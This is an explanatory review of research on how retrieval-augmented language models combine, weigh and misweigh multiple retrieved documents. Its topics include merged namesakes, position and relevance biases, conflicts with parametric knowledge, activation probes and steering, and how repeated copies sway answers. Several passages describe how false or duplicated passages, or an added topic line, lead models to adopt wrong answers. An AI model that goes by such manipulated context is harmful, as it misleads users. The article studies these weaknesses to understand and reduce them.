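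To score such answers, Lee and colleagues checked whether each fact appeared together with the right name. If m people share the name, the score is

(1/m) Σᵢ R(nameᵢ) · R(factᵢ),

where R is the share of the relevant words that appear in the answer. Words common to all the names, such as "Grundy", don't count. An answer that lists both sets of dates but neither first name therefore scores 0.

All five models scored between 0.70 and 0.80 when they received one relevant passage at a time. When they received the passages about all the namesakes together, their scores ranged from 0.23 for GPT-3.5 to 0.47 for GPT-4. Adding other retrieved passages lowered GPT-4's score further, to 0.36. This is good evidence that having several documents causes the drop, but the scores don't measure merging alone, because an answer that covers Felix correctly and ignores Joseph also loses half the points. Two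 worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's score from 0.47 to 0.65, so some of the failures probably came from misinterpreting the task, which was to cover all the namesakes.

A merged answer is hard to catch by comparing its words with the documents. In every setting, at least 84% of the words in the answers came from the passages. In the Grundy example, all the dates are correct, but the answer wrongly assigns them to one man. The models are from 2023 or early 2024, and current ones may well handle a case this simple.

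### Added links and lost qualifications

A passage saying that Bob's mother was born in New York doesn't establish that Bob was born there, to use an example from *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The conclusion would follow if other passages said that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Without those passages, a model that says Bob was born in New York has supplied the link itself. It does the same if it writes that the ferry stopped in March 2011 "because" of the bridge when no passage gives that cause.

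Forbidding models to infer anything the documents don't state would prevent some correct answers. One question in the study asked who originally voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The passages said that this was a video game and that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse in cartoons, but not that the game belonged to the Mickey Mouse series. The model inferred this and answered correctly. A strict evaluator would call the link unsupported, though few readers would object to it.

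How often models add false links is unclear. *RAGTruth* has a category for details that a model inferred without support, but it doesn't separate links between passages from other inferences.

The corpus contains a clear example of a lost qualification. A passage about 3D ultrasounds in pregnancy recommends weeks 20 to 32 for good pictures and adds that "the best pictures are between 24 and 30 weeks". One model recommended weeks 20 to 32 "for the best pictures". Both ranges come from the same passage, so this error doesn't require a second document. Condensing several similar passages into one sentence presumably gives a model more chances to make this error. Belem and colleagues found a related error, in which a summary turned one person's opinion into a general claim.

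Some systems shorten the passages before the generator receives them, which can remove qualifications. In the experiments by Levy and colleagues, pipelines that used the compression tool LLMLingua averaged 0.702 for faithfulness, compared with 0.775 for those without compression. The pipelines also differed in other ways, so compression may not explain the whole gap.

### What the model overlooks

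A model that overlooks a passage leaves out information. This omission becomes a hallucination if the model fills the gap with a guess, or says that the sources don't explain something when one of them does.

Models tend to make less use of material in the middle of a long prompt than at either end, a problem researchers call "lost in the middle". A common countermeasure is to reorder the passages, but when Levy and colleagues tried this, it raised faithfulness by only 0.01. This could be because newer models are less affected by position, or because these prompts were too short for position to matter.

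Belem and colleagues found that summaries covered a smaller share of the relevant points as the number of documents rose. But more documents also contain more points to cover, so this isn't clear evidence of a position effect. The researchers traced some of the incorrect bullet points to particular documents by looking for matching strings of 50 characters. For three of the five models, these came slightly more often from documents near the end of the prompt. Position can also influence which side a model takes when documents disagree, which is a different effect from missing a passage.

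A model may use one passage correctly but not detect that another contradicts it. To test this, Park and Lee inserted a passage with a wrong answer among the five retrieved ones and told the models to report any conflict. On Natural Questions, Mistral 7B reported the most conflicts, at 36%, while GPT-4o mini reported 12% and Orca 2 fewer than 1%. A passage usually still supports an answer that misses a conflict, but the answer presents a disputed point as settled.

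Models also present points from one document as if several documents shared them, an error that can't occur with a single document. When Belem and colleagues asked models for only the points that appeared in more than one news article, 59% to 67% of each model's errors were points that appeared in just one.

### Would better retrieval solve the problem?

One result from Levy and colleagues suggests that better retrieval may not make answers more faithful, although it should if models fill gaps when the documents lack the answer. They assembled RAG pipelines from interchangeable parts and scored 113 of them on faithfulness and on NDCG@10, a retrieval measure that counts relevant documents among the top ten results and gives more weight to those near the top. The correlation between the two scores was −0.01, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

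Anyone choosing a pipeline can't rely on a better retrieval score to predict a better faithfulness score. The two scores also depended on different parts of the pipeline. The network that turns text into vectors had the strongest association with retrieval but explained less than 2% of the variation in faithfulness. Rewriting the user's query and adding checks around the generator each explained about 22% of that variation.

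The correlation can't show whether better documents make a particular answer more faithful. Each data point combines two averages for a whole pipeline, and these come from different questions, 93 for retrieval and 56 for faithfulness. A generator that accurately repeats an irrelevant passage also gets a high faithfulness score, so the two scores could be unrelated even if good documents prevent a lot of guessing.

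There may also be a modest relationship that the data don't show. Levy and colleagues counted retrieval scores below 0.45 as weak and above 0.49 as strong, which suggests that the pipelines didn't differ much. The faithfulness scores are also noisy, which pulls the correlation towards 0. GPT-5.1's grades matched those of two human annotators fairly well on 50 answers (correlations of 0.83 and 0.77), but matched Claude Opus 4.7's less well on 220 (0.44). Even without this noise, a sample of 113 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.19 to 0.18.

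Joren and colleagues instead looked at individual answers, which this question requires. They call a set of documents sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer, whether or not that answer is true. People labelled the documents for 115 deliberately difficult questions this way and found them sufficient for 63. The table converts the paper's percentages into numbers of questions.

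| Model | Sufficient documents (63): wrong | Sufficient: declined | Insufficient documents (52): wrong | Insufficient: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9 | 1 | 21 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 3 | 8 | 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 7 | 19 | 28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11 | 3 | 10 | 38 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 16 | 2 | 18 | 29 |

Better retrieval could prevent many of the errors that models make with insufficient documents, but not those they make with sufficient ones. Claude had sufficient documents for 2 of its 21 wrong answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro for 9 of 30, and GPT-4o for 8 of 16. Insufficient documents therefore accounted for most of Claude's errors but only half of GPT-4o's, though the numbers are small and the models date from 2024.

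The table counts only wrong answers, so it misses unsupported answers that happened to be correct. On three larger datasets, the stronger models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient documents. Joren and colleagues think parametric knowledge explains most of this. If so, many of those correct answers were still unfaithful to the documents.

Retrieved documents can also make a model less likely to decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%, while GPT-4o's barely changed (34% to 31%). Joren and colleagues suspect that any context at all makes a model more confident. That may be right, but some of the drop is desirable because the documents answer many of the questions.

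Retrieving more passages can also make answers worse. Park and Lee took questions that models had answered correctly and added one passage designed to distract them. For the Nobel Prize question, the passage described the first winner of the Fields Medal, a mathematics award. GPT-4o mini lost 9% of its correct answers on answerable questions from Natural Questions, compared with 3% when the added passage was random. Ordinary search results can distract models too. On the same dataset, adding the sixth-ranked passage hurt five of seven models more than adding a random one did.

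Better retrieval may not help when documents contradict each other and offer no way to settle the question, a case that Joren and colleagues' definition also counts as insufficient. For the Kestrel Bay ferry, a perfect retriever would still return documents giving both dates, March 2011 and October 2012.

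## Which side does a model take when its documents conflict?

A model that receives both dates for the Kestrel Bay ferry may well give only one of them. Its choice depends partly on what it learned in training, how closely each passage's wording matches the question, and which passage comes first in the prompt. The number of passages that give each date and the names of their sources can matter too.

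### The pull of parametric knowledge

Early experiments set a single passage against what the model had learned. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions that a model had answered correctly from a passage and replaced the answer in the passage with another name, date or number. One altered passage stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. Asked whom the US fought in World War I, the model still answered "Germany". To measure this tendency, they used the memorization ratio,

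M = p_o / (p_o + p_s),

where p_o is the share of replies that give the original answer and p_s the share that give the substitute. If 17% of replies give the original and 47% the substitute, the ratio is 17/64, or about 27%.

The model was T5, further trained on question answering. Its ratio was 27% on test questions whose answers also appeared in that training data, but only 1.5% on the others. On the first group of questions, the ratio rose from under 15% for a version with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. The ratio was lower when the training passages were more relevant, probably because a model learns to rely on passages that usually contain the answer.

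A year later, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, repeated the test with a T5-based system that read 100 passages at once. When they changed the answer in every passage that contained it, the memorization ratio was only 3.6%. But when they changed a random half of those passages, the system gave the original answer 52% of the time and the substitute 25%. Chen and colleagues concluded that models use parametric knowledge to break ties between passages.

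The system may have favoured passages that made sense as well as answers it had learned. The substitute answers were random, so one altered passage said that "the 1936 Bills" won their division, although the team first played in 1960. The preference for the original answer shrank when the substitutes were more realistic.

In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked each of eight models a question without documents and had it write out the background to its answer. This text became the passage supporting the model's own answer. They then had ChatGPT write a coherent passage supporting an opposing answer. When the prompt contained only opposing passages, most models gave up their original answer. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, ChatGPT kept its own answer 4% of the time and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

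When models were given one passage supporting their own answer and one opposing it, the memorization ratio on PopQA ranged from 43% for ChatGPT to 65% for GPT-4. Xie and colleagues call this a strong confirmation bias because the ratios are much higher than with opposing passages alone, but a supporting passage should raise the ratio even in an unbiased model. It is fairer to compare the ratios with an even split of 50%. By that standard, GPT-4 was biased towards its own answer, while ChatGPT leaned slightly the other way. The best evidence for the bias is GPT-4's ratio of 80% on questions about the most popular subjects, which its training text presumably covered most often.

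### Events before and after training

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested somewhat newer models on news events from before and after their training cutoffs. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a true passage and a false one in a similar news style. One false passage said that two members of Congress tried to form a "Freedom First Caucus" in 2021, when the group was really called the America First Caucus. Each prompt contained only one passage, so the conflict was between the passage and the model's parametric knowledge.

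The table shows how often models adopted the false answer under two prompts. The baseline prompt said that the passage might be wrong and asked for the answer the model believed. The "verify" prompt asked the model to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then answer from it or decline.

| Model | Before cutoff: baseline | Before cutoff: verify | After cutoff: baseline | After cutoff: verify |
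|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.0% | 91.2% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 80.5% | 94.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 93.4% | 89.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 88.8% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 94.1% | 94.0% |

Parametric knowledge gave GPT-5.1 and o4-mini considerable protection against false passages about older events, but little against those about newer ones. The verify prompt removed much of that protection, even though it told the models to be careful. This is probably because it also made the passage the basis for the answer, and a fluent false passage can pass a check for relevance and consistency. On newer events, a prompt that gave the passage priority without asking for a check raised adoption of false passages in all five models.

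A different prompt warned of misleading passages and told models to put their own knowledge first. For older events, this restored 546 of the 552 correct answers that GPT-5.1 had given under the baseline prompt but lost under the verify prompt. Accuracy with true passages changed by less than a percentage point in every model. On a set of newer events, where a model may lack the knowledge to answer, o4-mini still adopted 75% of the false answers, compared with 82% under the baseline prompt. Gemini 3 Flash also judged the replies and no human checked its verdicts, but judging errors are unlikely to explain differences this large.

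Parametric knowledge can also be one-sided about older facts. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,094 questions on which web sources disagree and tested 32 models on them without documents. One question is about Mother Teresa's birth date, which some sources give as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. The best model, Kimi K3, gave both accounts for 52.4% of the questions and only one for 45.3%. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well.

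Pan and colleagues also counted how many documents in a large web collection supported each account. The larger the gap between the two counts, the more often models gave only one account, presumably the more common one. The collection is only a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training data. Still, if models use parametric knowledge to choose between conflicting retrieved documents, they will probably often favour the account that is already more common on the web.

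### Wording that matches the question

In ordinary use, the documents usually come from the web, and many questions have no agreed answer. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, matched the contested questions in ConflictingQA, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with real web paragraphs. They gave a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", told it to use only that text, and recorded its answer. A paragraph's win rate is how often the model gave that paragraph's answer across pairings with different opposing paragraphs. They ran every pair in both orders so that position would not affect the result.

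Four of the five models more often favored paragraphs whose wording was closer to the question, as measured by the kind of vectors that retrievers use. The exception was GPT-4, the strongest of the five. Readability and variety of vocabulary made no difference.

Since this was only a correlation, Wan and colleagues also edited the paragraphs. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end, which should have no effect. Adding scientific references or rewriting the text in a more objective tone had no effect on the win rate or lowered it. Adding a single opening line stating that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially.

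Wan and colleagues conclude that models rely too heavily on relevance and ignore cues that people use to judge credibility. The claim about credibility needs some qualification. They removed web addresses, dates and page headings, so the models couldn't use the most obvious signs of who had published a paragraph. A language model asked to improve the text wrote the references, so ignoring them isn't much of a failing. Some of the relevance edits also did more than add matching words. One inserted a sentence that made clear which answer the paragraph supported, and that clarity, rather than relevance, may have helped. The added opening line is the best evidence that relevance matters because it adds no information about the answer.

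Chen and colleagues' results also suggest that relevance affects which side a model takes. In their system, changing the answer in the quarter of passages with the highest retrieval scores switched the final answer in about 30% of cases, while changing it in a random quarter did so in 8%. On average, about 17 of the 100 passages contained the answer. When the researchers changed it in all but the three that the network weighted most heavily, the system still gave the original answer 69% of the time.

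### Order in the prompt

To isolate the effect of order, Xie and colleagues swapped the positions of the same two passages, one for the model's own answer and one against it. The table gives the memorization ratio on PopQA.

| Model | Passage for the model's answer first | Passage for the model's answer last |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 46.7% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4 | 60.9% | 62.7% |
| PaLM 2 | 38.6% | 72.2% |
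| Llama 2 7B | 33.3% | 82.8% |

ChatGPT slightly favoured whichever passage came first, while PaLM 2 and Llama 2 strongly favoured the last. Order alone must have decided about half of Llama 2's answers, and possibly more, since switches in opposite directions cancel out in these averages. For the same reason, order may have affected GPT-4's answers even though its average difference was small.

Yang and colleagues found a more consistent pattern in September 2026. All seven models they tested, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5, drew most heavily on the first passage when summarizing conflicting evidence. They estimated each passage's contribution with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among participants. A small language model scores how probable the finished answer is given every subset of the passages. A passage's contribution is the average increase in that score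 when it is added to a subset.

Suppose an answer about the ferry scores −3 with no passages, −1 with A alone, −2.5 with C alone and −0.8 with both. Adding A raises the score by 2 when there are no other passages and by 1.7 when C is already there, an average of 1.85. Adding C raises it by 0.5 without A and by 0.2 with A, an average of 0.35. Passage A therefore gets 1.85 of the total gain of 2.2, or 84% of the credit.

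For Llama 3.1 8B, the first passage received 69% of the credit when the passages described different people or things with the same name, and 35% when the passages took different perspectives on an issue. Equal shares would have been roughly 34% and 22%, given the average number of passages.

When Yang and colleagues shuffled the passages, the first still received the largest share, 59% for shared names and 47% for perspectives. They present this as evidence that shuffling doesn't remove the bias, but it is also the best evidence that position causes it, because the first passage in the original order might simply have been the most useful one. The scoring model may itself be sensitive to order. Larger or different scorers ranked the seven models in nearly the same way, but they could all share that weakness.

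These results don't show that current models always favour the first passage. Xie and colleagues counted which of two answers a model chose. This part of Yang and colleagues' work measured how much each passage shaped a summary, and a model can draw mostly on one passage while still mentioning the other side.

### Does the model register the conflict?

A model might take one side because its internal computation does not distinguish conflicting passages from consistent ones. Chen and colleagues tested whether their system assigned a lower probability to its answer when passages disagreed, as it should. On Natural Questions, the probability of the correct answer fell in 48% of cases when they altered a quarter of the relevant passages and in 52% when they altered all of them. Both figures are close to the 50% expected by chance, although those on a second dataset were higher, at 62% and 74%.

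Yang and colleagues looked inside the network instead. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The researchers took the activations h at the last token of prompts with conflicting passages and of matching prompts without the conflict. For each layer they then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes

P(conflict) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

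Training adjusts the probe's weights w and constant b but leaves the language model unchanged. If the probe can classify prompts it hasn't been trained on, the activations must contain information that separates the two groups.

The researchers evaluated the probes by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen conflicting prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen consistent one. Guessing gives 0.5. For most types of conflict, AUC exceeded 0.85 in the middle or later layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and GPT-OSS-20B showed similar patterns. But AUC stayed near 0.5 for news articles from the left, centre and right that differed in emphasis without directly contradicting one another.

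Some of this success may come from detecting shorter prompts rather than conflict, because the researchers often made the consistent prompts by deleting the conflicting passages. But length alone doesn't seem to be enough for a probe to succeed, since the probe failed on news articles even though those prompts also lost passages.

Even a real conflict signal need not affect the answer. Researchers fit the probe's weights to detect the signal, but the model's later layers have different weights and may make little use of it. The signal also indicates only that the passages disagree, not which one is right. A model could therefore detect the conflict and still follow the first passage.

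Researchers have to change a pattern of activations to find out whether it affects the answer. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* for conflicts between a passage and parametric knowledge, using four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared the average activations for a question alone with those for the same question after a false passage, such as one naming Lyon as the capital of France. Adding the difference to the activations moved answers towards parametric knowledge, and subtracting it moved them towards the passage. In Gemma 2 9B, the share of answers that matched only parametric knowledge rose from 33% to 81%. The pattern therefore influences which side a model takes, but these results concern conflicts between a passage and parametric knowledge, not between two passages.

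### Steering a model away from the first passage

Yang and colleagues used a similar intervention, called steering, to counter the bias towards the first passage. For a calibration set of one fifth of the data, they ran the model on each passage separately and averaged the resulting activations to get a neutral centre, μ. They also ran it on all the passages together, which gave activations c. In every layer, c lay closer to the direction of the first passage than neutral use of the passages would imply. They averaged both quantities over the calibration examples and computed a direction of length 1,

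u = (μ − c) / ‖μ − c‖.

The method adds u to the model's activations at every token while the model writes an answer to a new question. It requires no retraining or correct answers, but it requires access to the model's internals, so outside researchers can't apply it to closed models such as GPT-5.

The table gives accuracy on the three types of conflict that have one right answer. "Context steering" is a rival method that makes the model rely more on the whole prompt but isn't designed to balance the passages.

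| Model and type of conflict | No steering | Context steering | Yang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, faulty reasoning | 24.8% | 34.2% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, misinformation | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, changes over time | 19.5% | 34.7% | 38.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, faulty reasoning | 35.7% | 42.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, misinformation | 51.8% | 52.6% | 56.0% |
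| GPT-OSS-20B, changes over time | 63.2% | 65.5% | 64.1% |

Llama's gains are large, but its steered accuracy is still low. Yang and colleagues take the improvement as causal evidence that the bias originates in these activations. That conclusion is less certain because context steering, which does not target position, produced between about half and four fifths of the same gains in Llama. Correcting the order bias may therefore explain only part of the improvement. The direction u also reflects every other average difference between short prompts with one passage and long prompts with several.

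Steering made Llama's use of the passages more even on all three summary tasks. It made GPT-OSS-20B's use slightly less even when the passages differed only in how specific they were. Llama's faithfulness on the tasks in the table fell by 1 to 5 points, so some of its additional correct answers may have had less support from the passages. The researchers didn't test steering on models with more than 20 billion parameters.

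### When is taking a side a mistake?

A model has good reason to favour one document over another when the factor that decides its choice tends to indicate which document is correct. Suppose a model answers "October 2012" because the harbour board ran the ferry and would know when it stopped. That is a reasonable choice, even if the answer should also mention the other date. The choice would not be justified if the model gave the same answer only because the board's report came first in the prompt.

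Bayes' rule makes this precise. For two rival answers a and b, and some feature f of the passages, such as a's passage coming first,

P(a | f) / P(b | f) = [P(a) / P(b)] × [P(f | a) / P(f | b)].

A feature should change the odds only if it is more likely when one answer is true than when the other is. If a system shuffles its passages, a's passage is equally likely to come first whichever answer is true, so the last ratio is 1 and any effect of order is a mistake. If the system sorts passages by reliability, favoring the first one somewhat could help. An ordinary ranking sorts them by relevance instead, which is a much weaker reason to favor the first.

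Wording that matches the question is useful for discarding passages about something else. It is much less useful for choosing between two passages that both address the question. A line announcing the topic is no evidence that a passage is true, since anyone can add one to a false page.

The value of parametric knowledge depends on the question. Without a passage, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 78% of Lai and Huang's questions about older events, so it could often have used that knowledge to reject a false passage. On newer events, no model got more than 10% right without a passage. For these questions, GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer 92% of the time under the baseline prompt, but it also gave the right answer for 87% of the true passages. It seems to have accepted nearly every passage, and it had little basis for telling true from false, since both kinds were similar in length and style and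 named no source. Declining to answer more often would have reduced its false answers, but also its correct ones.

Giving only one account is not always a failure. Mother Teresa was born on August 26 and baptized on August 27, so a model that gives only August 26 as her birth date is correct, even though Pan and colleagues count its answer as incomplete.

Models do respond to good evidence when nothing opposes it. *From Evidence to Belief*, a 2025 paper on Bayesian norms, found that supporting evidence raised confidence in the correct answer in every model and dataset it tested. Conflicts are a harder test, and most of these experiments don't show whether models favour the better-supported side. Wan and colleagues used contested questions with no answer key, and Xie and colleagues measured whether models kept their own answers, correct or not. A more direct test would use questions with known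 answers and vary the strength of the evidence on each side, while keeping wording and order the same.

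## Do models mistake repetition for independent support?

Suppose a question has two possible answers, X and Y, which start out equally likely, and each independent report doubles the odds of the answer it gives. The retrieved set holds six documents. Four of them give X but are copies of one report, and the other two are independent reports of Y. If n_X and n_Y are the numbers of independent reports, then

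P(X) / P(Y) = 2^(n_X − n_Y).

Here n_X is 1 and n_Y is 2, so the odds of X are 1 to 2 and its probability is 1/3. A model that treats every copy as a separate report sets n_X to 4, which gives X odds of 4 to 1 and a probability of 4/5, so it would confidently pick X even though Y is more likely.

A model can also make the opposite mistake. If four reporters had each checked X for themselves, the correct value would be 4/5, but a model that dismissed them as copies would arrive at 1/3. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes how mistaking a relayed report for a new observation can count evidence twice, and how the reverse mistake can discard evidence.

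### Copies, sources and what lies between

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no fixed rule can avoid both errors using only the reports and their usual accuracy. On that information, the four copies look identical to the four separate checks, but the correct probabilities differ. Real documents contain more clues, such as a credit to a news agency or the same sentence in two newspapers. Paraphrasing removes the shared sentence and often the credit too. Expert fact-checkers leave the page and trace a repeated claim back to its origin, according to research cited in *LaunderBench* (2026).

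Some reports are only partly dependent. Two newspapers that interview the same harbour official share the official's mistakes but not each other's. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated what three agreeing reports from one source are worth when each report is right 65% of the time. If the correlation between any two reports being right is 0.3, the three are worth 1.7 independent reports. At 0.6 they are worth 1.27, and at 1 they are worth a single report. Three independent reports would multiply the odds that the claim is true by 6.4, three with a correlation of 0.3 by 2.9, and three copies by 1.9. Counting each source once is therefore too strict when its later reports add information.

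Copying is common in news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-identical text. For 18.9% of them, another outlet in the sample had published a near-copy. Of the 150 matching pairs they labelled, 82% shared a source, usually a news agency, a common owner or a syndication deal. The others matched only on boilerplate such as login pages. The true rate is probably higher than 18.9%, because the sample held 28% of the full collection, which left out many copies, and the software found none of the test articles that three language models had reworded.

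### The illusory truth effect

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, even without evidence for it. Psychologists first demonstrated this illusory truth effect in 1977. According to *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023), they usually attribute it to fluency, meaning that a familiar statement is easier to process and people take that ease as a sign of truth.

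A language model might give higher ratings of every kind to anything it has seen before, so higher truth ratings alone don't establish an illusory truth effect. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) therefore compared ratings of truth with ratings of importance, interest and sentiment in simulated social media. Repetition raised Gemma 3 4B's truth ratings more than its other ratings, as expected from the illusory truth effect. It raised Qwen 2.5 7B's truth ratings by 1.0 point but its importance ratings by 1.2, which looks more like a general response to repetition. The effect on truth ratings was very small for Llama 3.1 8B (0.1 points) and absent for GPT-5 nano.

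Researchers who work on retrieved documents have borrowed the name. The results are similar, but the causes may well differ. A person encounters the statement on separate occasions and partly remembers it, while a generator receives all the copies in one prompt.

### Paraphrases against distinct documents

In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) built GroupQA, a dataset of 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions and 15,058 web documents. GPT-4o wrote the questions, such as "Is nuclear power considered renewable?" The documents, about nine per question, came from Google searches for a "yes" and a "no" version of each question.

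In the main test, Naphade recorded each model's answers to 200 questions without documents, then supplied up to ten documents per question that all opposed the model's answer. The documents were either distinct web paragraphs or GPT-4o's paraphrases of one paragraph. The table shows how often each model changed its answer and the average number of documents needed when it did.

| Model | Changed: distinct | Changed: paraphrases | Documents needed: distinct | Documents needed: paraphrases |
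|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 "FL" | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

("FL" is the paper's own label and presumably stands for Flash-Lite.)

Paraphrases changed more answers in all four models. With 200 questions, the gaps of 6 or 7 points for Qwen and Llama could each be due to chance, but chance alone is somewhat unlikely to produce gaps in the same direction in all four models.

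However, with only one or two documents, distinct documents changed more of Llama's answers than paraphrases did. Paraphrases changed more answers when there were more documents. Repetition can't explain the difference at one document, since nothing has been repeated yet. GPT-4o's paraphrases may have been a little less convincing than the original text.

Many of these changes have nothing to do with repetition. Llama changed its answer after 1.27 distinct documents on average, so at least 73% of the changes came after just one document. For paraphrases, the same calculation gives at least 33%. Changing an answer after one good document can be reasonable, but changing it because of the fourth version of the same paragraph is a mistake, and the overall percentages count both kinds of change.

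Another weakness of the comparison is that an LLM judge rated about three quarters of the web documents as weak evidence, and one of the paper's sample paragraphs for "no" is just an entry from a bibliography. The calculation above also requires independent paragraphs. The distinct paragraphs had different text, but they may not have been independent, since web pages often repeat one another.

Models changed their answers much less often when Naphade started the prompt with one document for "yes" and one for "no" before adding more. Extra paraphrases soon stopped making much difference to Llama 3.1 70B, while distinct documents kept more of their influence. In smaller models, paraphrases still had more influence than distinct documents in some cases. The headline result therefore applies to one-sided retrieved sets, which a search for a popular myth might well return.

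When Naphade asked about conflicts between documents, the models flagged them about 90% of the time and matched documents to the right side at least 76% of the time. Many models can therefore report a disagreement that they don't weigh properly. Step-by-step reasoning didn't help, changing the average probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point. But the prompt asked for reasoning only after the model had answered, which encourages the model to justify that answer. Reasoning before answering might work better.

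### A second copy beats a better source

Xie and colleagues, and others since, found that models tend to favor the answer that most documents support. Models may be counting sources or merely responding to the amount of text. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) separated these two explanations.

The study tested 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and products. Each prompt contained two small tables that differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two values. Knowledge from training couldn't help, and neither value was more plausible than the other.

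To measure the influence of a source, they compared the model's probability for answer A in a prompt without sources, C, with its probability in the same prompt with a source for each table, C′:

source preference = P(A | C′) − P(A | C).

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 50% when neither table has a source. If that rises to 60% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, the preference for the agency is 10 percentage points. Schuster and colleagues averaged this preference over all the pairs, running each pair in both orders.

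Overall, the models preferred government agencies as sources, then newspapers, then individuals, whether named people or social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. That seems a sensible default for someone's date of birth, but it would be a poor rule for, say, allegations against a government.

Then they gave the social media side an advantage in three ways. The last column shows how far each moved the average preference compared with one table on each side.

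| Social media side | Copies of the table | Users named | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tables, each from a different user | 2 | 2 | 33.9 |
| One table that names both users | 1 | 2 | 6.2 |
| Two tables from the same user | 2 | 1 | 30.0 |

The models responded more to a second copy from the same user than to a second user. The second copy increased their preference for the social media answer by 30 points and made all 13 models favour it over the government's, while a second user's name added about 6 points. A reader who counted sources would instead ignore the second copy and respond to the second user. Repeating a table with no source also increased the models' preference for it.

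Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, found that splitting a text into several records can give it more weight, even when nothing is repeated. They took 160 words from a document on one side of a contested question and presented them, in the same order, as either one record or four. In four small models, splitting the text raised the probability share of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 points. RAG systems routinely cut documents into chunks, so a long page could outweigh a short one partly because it arrives in more pieces.

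Schuster and colleagues also told models to assess the sources, adding that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This weakened the effect but in most cases didn't restore the original ranking.

Fine-tuning worked better. They kept a frozen copy of Gemma 3 4B as a "teacher" and trained a second copy, the "student", to give the same probabilities as the teacher when one of the tables appeared twice. The quantity to minimize was

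L = 0.2 · D(teacher, no repeat ‖ student, no repeat) + 0.8 · D(teacher, no repeat ‖ student, repeat),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences in place, and the second penalizes it for responding to the repeat. Training used newspapers and named people as sources, and the test used government agencies and social media users.

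This, together with a prompt about credibility, cut the shift caused by repetition by 79.2% (from 45.9 points to 9.6) in the comparison between a government agency and a table without a source, but it also weakened the model's preference for the agency from 29.6 points to 21.5. In the comparison between the agency and a social media user, the shift fell by 78.3%.

Those reductions are large, but they were measured on one small model and only with exact copies, which a program could delete beforehand. It is unknown whether the training would also work on paraphrases in ordinary prose. All the main tests also required the models to choose without any reasoning. When "can't be answered" was added as a third option, most models still gave it less than half the probability, although nothing in the prompt could settle the question.

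### When nobody disputes the fact

Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, studied the simpler case in which every document supports the same answer. Their 1,900 questions concern invented events, so models answered at most 4% correctly without documents. Each event has documents in five genres: news, blogs, social media, corporate texts and encyclopedia articles. GPT-4o confirmed that each document alone was enough to answer the question.

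The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column comes from a larger set of 2,756 questions, on which accuracy with single documents was one or two percentage points higher overall.

| Model | One document | Five copies | Five paraphrases | Five genres | One encyclopedia article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.2 | 52.5 | 56.7 | 77.2 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.6 | 66.3 | 67.3 | 86.9 | 84.4 |
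| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6 | 72.1 | 71.6 | 87.8 | 84.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 68.9 | 68.2 | 67.7 | 80.1 | 82.4 |

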